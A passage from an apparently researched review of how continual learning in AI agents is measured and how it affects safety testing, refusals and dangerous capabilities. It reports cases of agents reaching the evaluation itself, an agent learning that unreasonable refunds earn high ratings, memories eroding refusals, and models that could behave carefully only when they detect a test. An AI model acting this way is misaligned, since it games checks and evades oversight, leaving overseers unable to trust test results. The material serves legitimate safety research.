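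Compaction can change the content of an agent's memory as well as its length. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that reduced 2,416 memory entries to 106. It had inferred a limit on its moves from a bar on the screen, filed that inference under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as fact afterward. Testers can choose one compaction setting in advance or publish results for two. Publishing only the better of two results, as Epoch AI did for a time, makes it more likely that chance has raised the score.

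A low score can also come from weak elicitation. Some agents in Continual-ARC learned almost nothing until their instructions specified what to save. Testers can check for this by running a test with and without such instructions. They can also compare an agent with Continual-ARC's simple program, which stores every example and shows it to the model again. If an agent with a sophisticated memory does worse than this program, something is probably wrong with what it saves or how it retrieves that information.

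For agents with an external memory, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests blocking the agent from writing to the memory, blocking it from reading the memory, or clearing the memory. For example, if an agent performs just as well when it can't read its notes, the notes weren't helping, even if they were accurate.

### Contamination after publication

Once a test is public, contamination can raise or lower a model's learning score. If the model has memorised the answers, it will do well even without experience and have little left to gain. Practice on similar tasks may instead help it learn the new ones faster, which increases its gain. Subtracting a control score can't correct for both effects.

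The most direct protection against contamination is to keep tasks private, as ARC Prize and ByteDance do with most of theirs. But outside researchers then have to work with the public tasks, which are the most exposed. *Schema* (2026), for example, tested a new method on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games because the others aren't available for general academic use.

Another protection is to generate new details for each test, as Trainee-Bench's templates allow. This makes memorised answers useless, but a model may still have learned the underlying rules. Continual-ARC changes a puzzle's input on every visit, but every system gets the same sequence of inputs, and the puzzles and their solutions are public. Lenton and colleagues therefore check outside entries by running the code themselves on 50 private rules. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 wrote these rules, and no person has tried them, so the rules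 may be easier for closely related models.

An agent that can run code may also find the answers during the test. In an early run of Continual-ARC, one harness gained access to the evaluation itself, and the researchers now confine every harness they test.

### Is learning ability one trait?

If learning ability is a single trait, different tests should rank the same models in much the same order. The tests share too few models to check this properly. The main comparison in EdgeBench and the June study of Continual Learning Bench each covered five models, but only GPT-5.4 was in both. EdgeBench and Learn2Play share only DeepSeek V4 Pro. The three models in Continual-ARC's main results (Qwen3.5-9B, GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna) and the two that Trainee-Bench tested over two days appear in none of these three studies.

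The few results that compare the same models across benchmarks are inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rank in that order on both ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness and Learn2Play in OpenCode, but two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. By contrast, in Philip and colleagues' version of Continual Learning Bench, Sol gained more than Opus 5 with every method of retaining experience. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each improved by about 12 points between the second and twelfth hours of EdgeBench tasks, but their scores stayed roughly flat over repeated playthroughs in EBR-bench's first results.

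Rankings also differ within a single benchmark. In the June study, the five models that kept their full history had this order of gains on each task:

| Task | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Codebase | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Disease studies | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Database | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
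| Poker | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Sales forecasts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between model rankings averages about 0.2 across all pairs of these tasks, and about 0.5 without poker, where the results are especially noisy. Noise lowers the correlations, so the models' true learning abilities may be more consistent across tasks than these averages would indicate.

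Learn2Play offers a larger comparison because all 11 models played two kinds of game. Ten games repeat exactly, and the other ten keep the same rules but change details such as the characters or layout. The rank correlation between the two sets of games is about 0.8 for average scores and 0.55 for learning gains. With only 11 models, the true correlation for learning gains could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9.

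Li and colleagues also had seven models play some games both with exact repeats and with changed details. Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest and Qwen 3.8 Max slowest on the exact repeats, but Qwen improved fastest and Sonnet came sixth when the details changed. Part of this reversal may be chance, but remembering what worked last time and learning why it worked could well be separate abilities. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) looks at agents that do machine learning research and separately measures how earlier experience affects their starting point, exploration and final result.

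Agreement between tests wouldn't be enough to show that they measure learning ability, because a generally stronger model may do better on all of them without being a better learner. Researchers would need to run a few dozen systems through several tests and compare the systems' gains after accounting for their starting scores. Until then, reporting what a system learned, and under what conditions, is safer than giving it a general learning score.

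### A minimum protocol

An evaluator could avoid most of these problems with the following steps. Several of them come from *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*.

1. Choose tasks that have something in common to learn, and invent their rules or keep them private. Leave out any task that the system nearly solves without experience.
2. Before testing, write down the model version, harness, memory, compaction setting, instructions and limits on time and computing. Keep them the same in every run, apart from the planned comparisons.
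3. Run the system with its experience and again with that experience erased. Use the same tasks, order and number of attempts, and make every scored attempt count equally. Then repeat the pair of runs with the tasks in a different order.
4. To test a memory system, compare it with the full history, with a fixed set of reference documents, and with extra computing in place of memory. This shows whether the memory adds anything to these simpler aids.
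5. Run enough pairs to measure the gain, and include the noise from both kinds of run in the margin of error.
6. Repeat the test with clear advice about what to save and when to reread it.
7. Measure each skill before learning, immediately afterwards, and again after other work. Include new examples of the same kind of task, and at least one task whose rules have changed.
8. If people take part, give them the same information and incentives as the AI system, and report everyone's results.
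9. Publish the starting score, final score, raw gain and normalized gain, along with the number of attempts, the time and the cost.

The number of pairs an evaluator needs depends on how much single runs vary. If both kinds of run vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, estimating the gain with a standard error of 2 points takes 13 pairs (2 × 5² ÷ 2² = 12.5, rounded up). Most of the tests in the first table used between one and five runs.

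Retention after other work also needs its own figure:

share retained = gain after other work ÷ gain immediately after learning

If A's gain of 6 points falls to 3 after 50 other tasks, A has retained half of it. For B, which gained only 0.4 points, the retained share would be almost entirely noise. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends reporting this share only when the initial gain is positive, but requiring a gain clearly larger than its margin of error would be safer.

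## Whether learning ability matters more for safety than present skill

AI developers and government institutes mostly test new models for dangerous skills, such as helping to make a biological weapon, before release. If a system keeps learning after that, the results may stop being accurate while people are still using it. The argument for measuring learning ability as well runs as follows:

1. A safety test describes a system as it was on the day of the test, usually before release.
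2. A learning system gains skills after release that it didn't have during the test.
3. Learning may also change what the system aims at, or what it is willing to do.
4. Some of these changes are dangerous and happen before anyone tests the system again.
5. Test results can therefore expire while the system is in use, and testers can't tell how long they will last without knowing how fast the system learns.

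Someone could accept all five steps and still think present skill is the greater danger. The argument shows at most that testing present skill is not enough.

### Versions of the argument

When Epoch AI launched EBR-bench in July 2026, it briefly argued that if a system can pick up unfamiliar tasks as it works, testers will find it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities before release. This version of the argument doesn't assume any change in the system's aims.

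The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies the argument to systems whose weights change while people use them. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and has limited ability to exploit security flaws. Over the next six months, it learns more about attacks from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also starts to refuse less often, which can happen without anyone attacking it. Many users who object to a refusal are legitimate, so a system that learns from user satisfaction may learn to give in to anyone who objects.

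CodeBot's safety training is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so it could forget its refusals the same way it can forget an old skill. Constant testing might not solve the problem, because CodeBot would also learn from the tests. It could learn to be more careful only when a conversation looked like a test.

A 2026 series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, makes the broadest version of the argument. The series counts any lasting update after release as continual learning, including notes and shared memories. The post on safety, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, is mainly about how a system's values could change and why developers might be unable to prevent it.

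### How learning might change a system's aims

One of the three routes the post describes is that the job itself rewards bad behaviour. Developers can remove harmful tasks from their own training material but have much less control over what a system encounters at work. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. The post also cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. This shows that an ordinary task can reward concealment, but the post doesn't present it as evidence that the agent became deceptive in other work.

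Reflection could also change an agent's values. The researcher Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person with ordinary moral views might decide that all their values are ways of increasing welfare. That could lead to more concern for animals, but an extreme version could justify killing people to end suffering. An AI agent might reflect this way when its goals conflict, when its developer encourages it to, or when its instructions don't cover a new situation. A chatbot without memory loses any conclusion when the chat ends, but an agent with lasting memory could save the conclusion and act on it in later sessions.

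In the last route, a goal that one copy of a system acquires can spread to other copies through a shared memory or shared weight updates. The post draws on an argument by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a copy a reason to shape later ones. The evidence so far is indirect, because it comes from cases where people did the spreading. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that bring out the same persona in other chats.

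Ten people also answered a survey about an earlier draft of the series, and one asked that their answers not be published. Eight of nine respondents expected continually learning language-model agents to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected this reflection to change those goals significantly in early transformative systems, meaning systems that could do most of the world's full-time jobs or work that earns more than half of the world's wages. Five of seven thought it less than 50% likely that continual learners would be widespread within three years. Everyone who answered the question expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to retrain a system for harmful purposes. The organisers called the survey "fairly low-effort", and with so few respondents it mainly shows that researchers disagree.

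### Learning after the safety work is done

Developers do much of their safety training and testing after a model has done most of its learning, which gives them a chance to find and correct problems. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that developers lose it when a system keeps learning after release.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. A released model can still find some of it with a search tool, but its context window limits how much it can process. A system that kept learning could absorb much more over time. An attacker could also feed it the material piece by piece, which would be harder to detect than a whole harmful dataset sent to one of today's retraining services.

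Long memories also make a system's behaviour harder to test. Testers can invent a memory as large as one an agent would build up over months, but they would find it much harder to reproduce the way each event led to the next, and the agent may behave differently without that history. Testing the agent regularly after release would avoid the problem but could be very expensive.

### Two systems and a danger threshold

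Suppose a system becomes dangerous when it scores 60 on a test of some harmful skill. System A scores 50 at release and gains 1 point a day. System B scores 30 and gains 5 points a day. The time each takes to become dangerous is:

days to threshold = (60 − starting score) ÷ points gained per day

| Day | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 55 | 55 |
| 6 | 56 | 60 |
| 10 | 60 | 80 |

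A would look more dangerous than B in a test at release, but B reaches the threshold of 60 on day 6 and A on day 10. After a week, A scores 57 and B scores 65. To stay below 60 for the whole week, A would have to start below 53 and B below 25.

The example assumes that both systems learn at a steady rate, but most learning curves flatten. If B gained 5 points on the first day and each later gain were half the previous day's, its score would approach 40 and never reach 60.

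Testers would also have to estimate the learning rate, which is usually harder to measure than a score. If B's true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 7 points a day, B might cross the threshold as early as day 5 or as late as day 10. A 2-point error in B's starting score would shift the crossing by less than half a day.

### The case for present skill

A system that scored 65 at release would be dangerous immediately, even if it never learned anything else. Models with fixed weights can already do long and difficult work, so the most urgent question may be what they can do at release.

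METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. This growth comes from better models, each of which developers can test before release.

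The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

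A more serious objection is that time horizons may greatly overstate what models can do in a real workplace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which uses a separate index of model capabilities instead of METR's measurements.

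Other results suggest that models are weaker at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

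These results weaken the claim that present models can do whole jobs, but they don't settle whether present skill or learning ability matters more. Part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity with the workplace, which also seemed to slow METR's outside contractors. If so, a model that learned the workplace could become much more capable after release. But a model that would make a poor employee could still be dangerous, since one successful cyberattack could do serious damage.

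Many harms don't depend on public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists three: criminals or hostile states could steal the weights, a company's employees could misuse a model, and AI agents working inside the company could pursue goals that nobody intended. METR considers testing before release necessary but insufficient, and wants companies to test at least before widespread internal use. It worries that tests come too late, while the argument about learning is that they come too early. Both can be true of the same system if a company lets an agent learn from its internal work for months and tests it only when preparing for public release.

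Testers can also examine some learning before release. A model with fixed weights learns only from the text it is given, which testers can supply. They can give it a manual on a dangerous subject, let it practise with corrections, and measure both the skill it starts with and the skill it can reach. Epoch AI did something similar with its strategy guide for EBR-bench.

Testers can't try every possible text, and they may underestimate a model if users have better software than they do. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with the harness, the software used to run the model. A safety test run only in the weaker harness would have missed much of what the model could do.

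### Starting skill, learning rate and access to practice

The two sides can be combined by treating risk as a product of three things: what a system can do at the start, how much it learns from practice, and how much relevant practice it gets. In the simplest case:

later skill = starting skill + gain per day of practice × days of practice

Suppose System B gains 5 points from a day's practice but can practise the harmful skill only one day in ten. Although B learns more from each day of practice than A, it then needs 60 days to reach the threshold at which it becomes dangerous, while A, which practises every day, still needs ten.

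Copies that share a memory can have the opposite effect. If ten copies of A each practise for a day and every lesson is new to the others, they collect ten days of experience and could all reach 60 after one day. In reality many of their lessons would overlap, so reaching 60 would take longer.

Systems also need useful feedback to learn from practice. In Continual Learning Bench, systems made little progress on the disease studies, where they never saw their scores. An agent that writes attack software can run it and see right away whether it works, but an agent that designs a biological weapon presumably can't learn much from its mistakes without access to a laboratory. A moderate learning rate could therefore be more worrying in computer security than a high one in biology. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting which tasks a system learns from and what feedback it receives, even if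 they can't change how fast it learns.

The formula has two weaknesses. Starting skill and learning rate aren't independent, because a model that already knows a subject may also learn more of it from each day's practice. The formula also leaves out whether the model is willing to use its skills. If CodeBot could already write malware but refused to, it would become more dangerous if it stopped refusing, even without gaining any skill. A safety test therefore needs to measure how learning affects refusals separately from how it affects ability.

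### Context, memory and weights

The argument that tests expire has different force depending on where a system stores what it learns:

| Where learning is stored | Lasts after the session | Testers can reproduce it before release | People can inspect and remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | No, unless the harness saves it | Largely | Yes |
| External memory | Yes | Partly | Usually, if it is plain text |
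| Weights | Yes | Only by testing the changed model | Not reliably |

The argument is weakest for learning in the context window, because starting a new session with an empty history returns the user to the model that the testers examined. This protection is weaker in long sessions, where the agent can build up a history that no tester has seen.

An external memory lasts longer, but its owner can edit or clear it, which is why the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative leaves memory out of its argument. The LessWrong post counts readable memories as a possible benefit, because they give overseers something to check besides the agent's actions and reasoning. But one survey respondent warned that there could be too much text for people to review. An agent whose lessons and personality are all in text files could also copy itself by giving those files to another model, without stealing any weights.

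The argument is strongest when learning changes the weights, especially if nothing limits how far they can move from the tested version. In January 2026, the initiative acknowledged that continual learning at scale had not reached leading models and thought it was still some way off. According to the LessWrong post, companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release systems with unlimited, unreadable updates. The post describes it as plausible that they will keep such systems mostly for internal use and for trusted partners working on hard research problems, unless competitors or regulators push them to do otherwise. But it expresses uncertainty about how likely this is, and it predicts that other developers will eventually release open versions, which could put pressure on companies to follow. If companies do keep these systems internal, the first dangerous changes might happen where outside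 testers have the least access.

### Which premises have evidence

By definition, a safety test describes a system as it is on the day of the test. This matters little if the model and its memory stay the same, but much more if either changes.

Continual Learning Bench and the improvement that Ou found on EBR-bench now give good support to the premise that systems gain skills after release. In both cases the systems improved with practice and kept what they learned as text, with their weights unchanged. But the tests cover harmless skills, so they don't show whether a system would learn a dangerous one as easily.

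There is less evidence that learning changes a system's aims. The evidence for the three routes in the LessWrong post is mainly comparisons with people and a few isolated cases. Changes in behaviour are easier to test than changes in aims, and researchers have begun testing whether learning weakens refusals and other safe behaviour.

Whether dangerous changes happen before the next test is still conjecture. It depends on how quickly systems learn dangerous skills, how much practice they get, and how often testers return. The evidence therefore supports testing learning ability alongside present skill, but not ranking it higher. Frequent releases lead to more tests, since each new model gets its own, but those tests may not cover a new model using the memory that an older one built up. A user can give it that memory, and lessons can pass between models this way. In Continual-ARC, Qwen3.5-9B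 did better with notes that GLM had written.

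## How dangerous skills and safe behaviour change as systems learn

Learning can change both a system's dangerous skills and how readily it uses them, but researchers have mostly studied these changes separately. They measure skill by training a model further and testing how much harm it could help with. To measure behaviour, they give an agent some experience and check whether it still refuses harmful requests and avoids risky actions.

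### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download and train further. Testing only the released version could miss what an attacker might train it to do. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in computer attacks (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They had in mind an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

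One copy learned only to stop refusing, while the others also practised the skills. The biology copy worked on biology questions with a web browser. The cyber copy worked on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the player has to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers then tested the cyber copy on harder puzzles and simulated networks.

They compared the results with those of three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

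The biology copy improved substantially on many tests. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the end of refusals and to the browser, not to new biological skill. The released model had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 but refuses to give them. If training ends the refusals and teaches it six more answers, its score rises from 0 to 66, though it has learned only six answers. A learning curve for dangerous skills should therefore start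 from a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

The cyber copy of gpt-oss barely improved on the original. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any simulated network attack without hints. The original had never refused these tasks, so refusals had not been hiding any skill. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon.

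The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues thought that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models. They didn't give the other open models the same training, so their comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead and can't show whether gpt-oss learns dangerous skills faster or slower than the others.

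METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judged that it had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. METR's main remaining concern was the danger level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for High in biology beforehand but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came. OpenAI's study also left out better-resourced developers, such as a biology start-up that might retrain the model extensively for good reasons and publish the result for others to build on.

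### What researchers have measured since

The finding on computer attacks is probably the most outdated. General weaknesses held gpt-oss back, and general ability has risen quickly since, as METR's time horizons show. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites evidence from Folkerts and colleagues that the chance of success in cyber tests rises in a regular way as models become more capable. In biology, it finds that models now help a great deal with information and substantially with design, but that their help with carrying out a whole project is low and uncertain.

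These comparisons are between different released models, not the same model before and after further training. They show that models are now more skilled when released, but not whether further training by an attacker adds more skill than it did in 2025.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case testing of this kind a necessary step before an open release. They cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and one without them widens as models get larger. A small gap in gpt-oss would therefore give little reassurance about a larger model.

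Leaving dangerous material out of the original training seems to limit what later training can do. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered text resist harmful retraining much better than models whose developers add safeguards afterwards. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its biology scores, but halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing the hazardous parts.

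### Safer after a few ordinary tasks

Most safety tests for agents present a harmful request at the start of a session. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Sun, Liu and Weng tested whether the timing matters. They wrote 400 harmful requests for agents working with simulated tools such as email, bank accounts and medical records. Before each request, the agent completed zero to 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the agent then did or intended anything harmful.

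All seven models became safer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each handled safely:

| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 | +52.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 | +38.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 72.5 | +28.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 79.1 | +20.0 |
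| Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 67.4 | +14.3 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 75.0 | +13.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 | +8.9 |

The models' scores rose by very different amounts, and much of the difference comes from how far each model started from a perfect score. Five of the seven, including those with the largest and smallest gains, closed about half of that distance, and the other two closed about a third.

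The ordinary tasks contained nothing about safety, so the models had no safety lesson to learn from them. Sun and colleagues suspect that a series of routine requests makes a model behave more like a careful agent. Most of the benefit remained when they kept the requests but replaced the agent's replies with stock phrases or random text. When they replaced the requests with random text, Llama 3.3 70B gained only 2 points instead of 38. But Qwen3.5 9B gained 20 points with random text, more than it did with real requests, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

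The effect also appeared on two existing safety benchmarks, with average gains of 23 points on AgentHarm and 8 on Agent-SafetyBench. Sun and colleagues recommend giving agents five to ten routine tasks before making them available to users. That may help, but Llama 3.1 8B still mishandled 42% of harmful requests after 20 tasks. Each new session would also need its own warm-up.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

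A developer may train a model to behave safely and later train it to be more useful. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested whether the later training undoes the safety training. The study used four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights and 144 tasks with simulated tools.

Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the amount. A careful agent looks up the records or asks instead of guessing. Refusing can also be dangerous, as in a task that asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building.

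Plaut had expected the models to start out safe and get worse. Instead, all four scored badly from the start, about 1.4 to 1.7 out of 3 according to one of the two AI judges, because they tended to act before they had enough information. He therefore trained them on safety first and then on helpfulness, using pairs of attempts in which one was better than the other. He measured what survived with this formula:

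safety persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) ÷ (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

If a model scores 2.5 on safety after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, its persistence is (2.34 − 1.5) ÷ (2.5 − 1.5), or 84%. Plaut found this average at both training strengths he tried. When helpfulness training came first, an average of only 4% or 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training, depending on the training strength.

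The safer models were also less helpful. Across all the training methods, the change in one score accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. Some behaviour scores well on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options, and the training data contained examples of it. But none of the trained models learned to do this consistently, even when Plaut rewarded both qualities. Sun and colleagues saw a worse trade-off when they trained Qwen3 4B on examples of ordinary tasks and of refusing harmful ones. It became safer, but its score on a test of ordinary multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17%.

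Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been weak, in which case the 84% would be poor evidence of how durable the safety training was. He also used only one training method and one benchmark.

### Agents that change themselves

In both of those studies, the researchers chose what experience the system would have. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that decides when and what to change, is guided by some measure of success, and keeps the changes after the session ends. Experiments on such agents have mostly found that they become less safe.

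In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models save lessons from harmless web and household tasks. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the agents retrieved the three most relevant lessons at each step. When later given harmful tasks, the agents carried out more of them than before, with every model and on all three benchmarks.

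Retrieved lessons make the prompt longer, which can itself change a model's behaviour. As a control, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that agents carried out:

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Extra text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
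| Qwen3 235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Taken alone, Claude's rise of five points could be chance, but all five models show the same pattern. The lessons described how to complete tasks but not when to stop, and retrieving more of them made GPT-4o less safe. Safety did not recover in runs of up to 800 steps.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) separately studied changes to an agent's memory, weights, tools and workflow. Changes to memory reduced refusals the most. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B at first refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests. After three rounds of summarising strategies from ordinary software repairs, it refused 54.4%. The share it fully carried out rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor fully carried out the remaining 25%, so the drop in refusals overstates the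 increase in harm.

Models that trained on tasks they had set themselves also became less safe, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. One computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. In two 7-billion-parameter models, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

With memory, the change could be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it had learned that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply. This is one run with ten test questions at each check, but it shows how a safety result can become outdated, since a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

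Changes to an agent's workflow can also make it less safe. Shao and colleagues used a program to improve a coding agent's workflow by trial and error. The best version wrote three answers and combined them, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

The tool experiments are weaker evidence about learning because they had no earlier score for comparison. Agents wrote or reused unsafe tools in 65.5% of cases on average, and even the best model rejected only about 7% of outside programs with hidden malicious code. These failures are serious, but they may reflect an existing weakness at spotting security flaws rather than a decline caused by experience.

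### Partial remedies

Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its original score.

Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks. This largely prevented the decline in GPT-4o's safety, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

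Text memories are easier to undo than changes to weights, but deleting a bad one may not be enough. By the time someone finds it, the agent may have turned it into a tool or passed it to another agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair these derived tools and copies, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

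### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | Experience | Where it is stored | What the main score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Ordinary tasks in one session | Context window | Avoiding harmful requests | Safer |
| Plaut | Training on safety, then helpfulness | Weights | Avoiding risks, mostly in legitimate tasks | Most of the gain survived |
| Zhao and colleagues | Lessons from harmless tasks | External memory | Carrying out harmful tasks | Less safe |
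| Shao and colleagues | The agent's own tasks, strategies and revisions | Memory, weights and workflow | Mostly refusing or avoiding harm | Less safe |

Different benchmarks can't fully explain the opposite results. Sun and Zhao both used Agent-SafetyBench, though Zhao used only its web tasks and a different judge. Sun's models became about 8 points safer on it, while Zhao's carried out 2 to 7 points more of the harmful tasks.

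Where experience is stored doesn't explain this contrast either, because a retrieved memory enters the context window, so in both experiments the model was reading text about earlier work. The contrast probably came from what that text contained. Sun's agents saw the whole session, including every request, and most of the safety gain seemed to come from the requests. Zhao's agents saw selected advice on how to complete a task. On Sun's own benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B was safe in 62% of cases after 20 real tasks, but in 86% when a stock reply replaced the record of its work. This fits the idea that records of completed work make a model more ready to act. But on AgentHarm, real and stock replies improved safety equally on average, so the idea needs a direct test.

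Storage matters more for how long the effect lasts. The studies that changed weights also used different training methods. Plaut's method held each model close to its previous version, so the helpfulness training started from a safe model and could not move far from it. He argues that this can't fully explain why the effects of safety training persisted, because the same restraint applied during the safety training, which changed the models much more.

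Success and refusal scores also measure different things. An agent carries out a harmful task only if it is both willing and able, so its success rate can rise because it has become more skilled, even if it is no more willing. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where lessons had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lesson had mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. Some agents had therefore seemed safe only because they were incompetent. A refusal score avoids this problem but counts an agent that tries and fails as unsafe.

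A system's starting point also limits how much its safety can change. The coding agent that refused 99.4% of requests could hardly improve, and Llama 3.1 8B, which was safe in 5.7% of cases, could hardly get worse. But Qwen3 8B already carried out 65% of harmful web tasks in Zhao's experiment and still got worse, so a drift towards the middle can't explain all the results.

### What small and open models leave unknown

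Sun tested models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and Plaut's largest model had 14 billion. Researchers use open models partly because they can train them and examine their inner workings. Closed services are also expensive to test on this scale, and their separate filters may block a harmful request before the model responds. The results therefore come from models without the filters that protect many commercial products.

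Zhao and Shao found problems with saved experience in closed models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the effect isn't limited to small models. The evidence on weights comes from open models with at most 70 billion weights. None of the four studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Stronger models might apply old lessons more carefully, or they might cause more harm by following them more effectively. They are also harder to test because, as Tse and colleagues note, frontier models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use.

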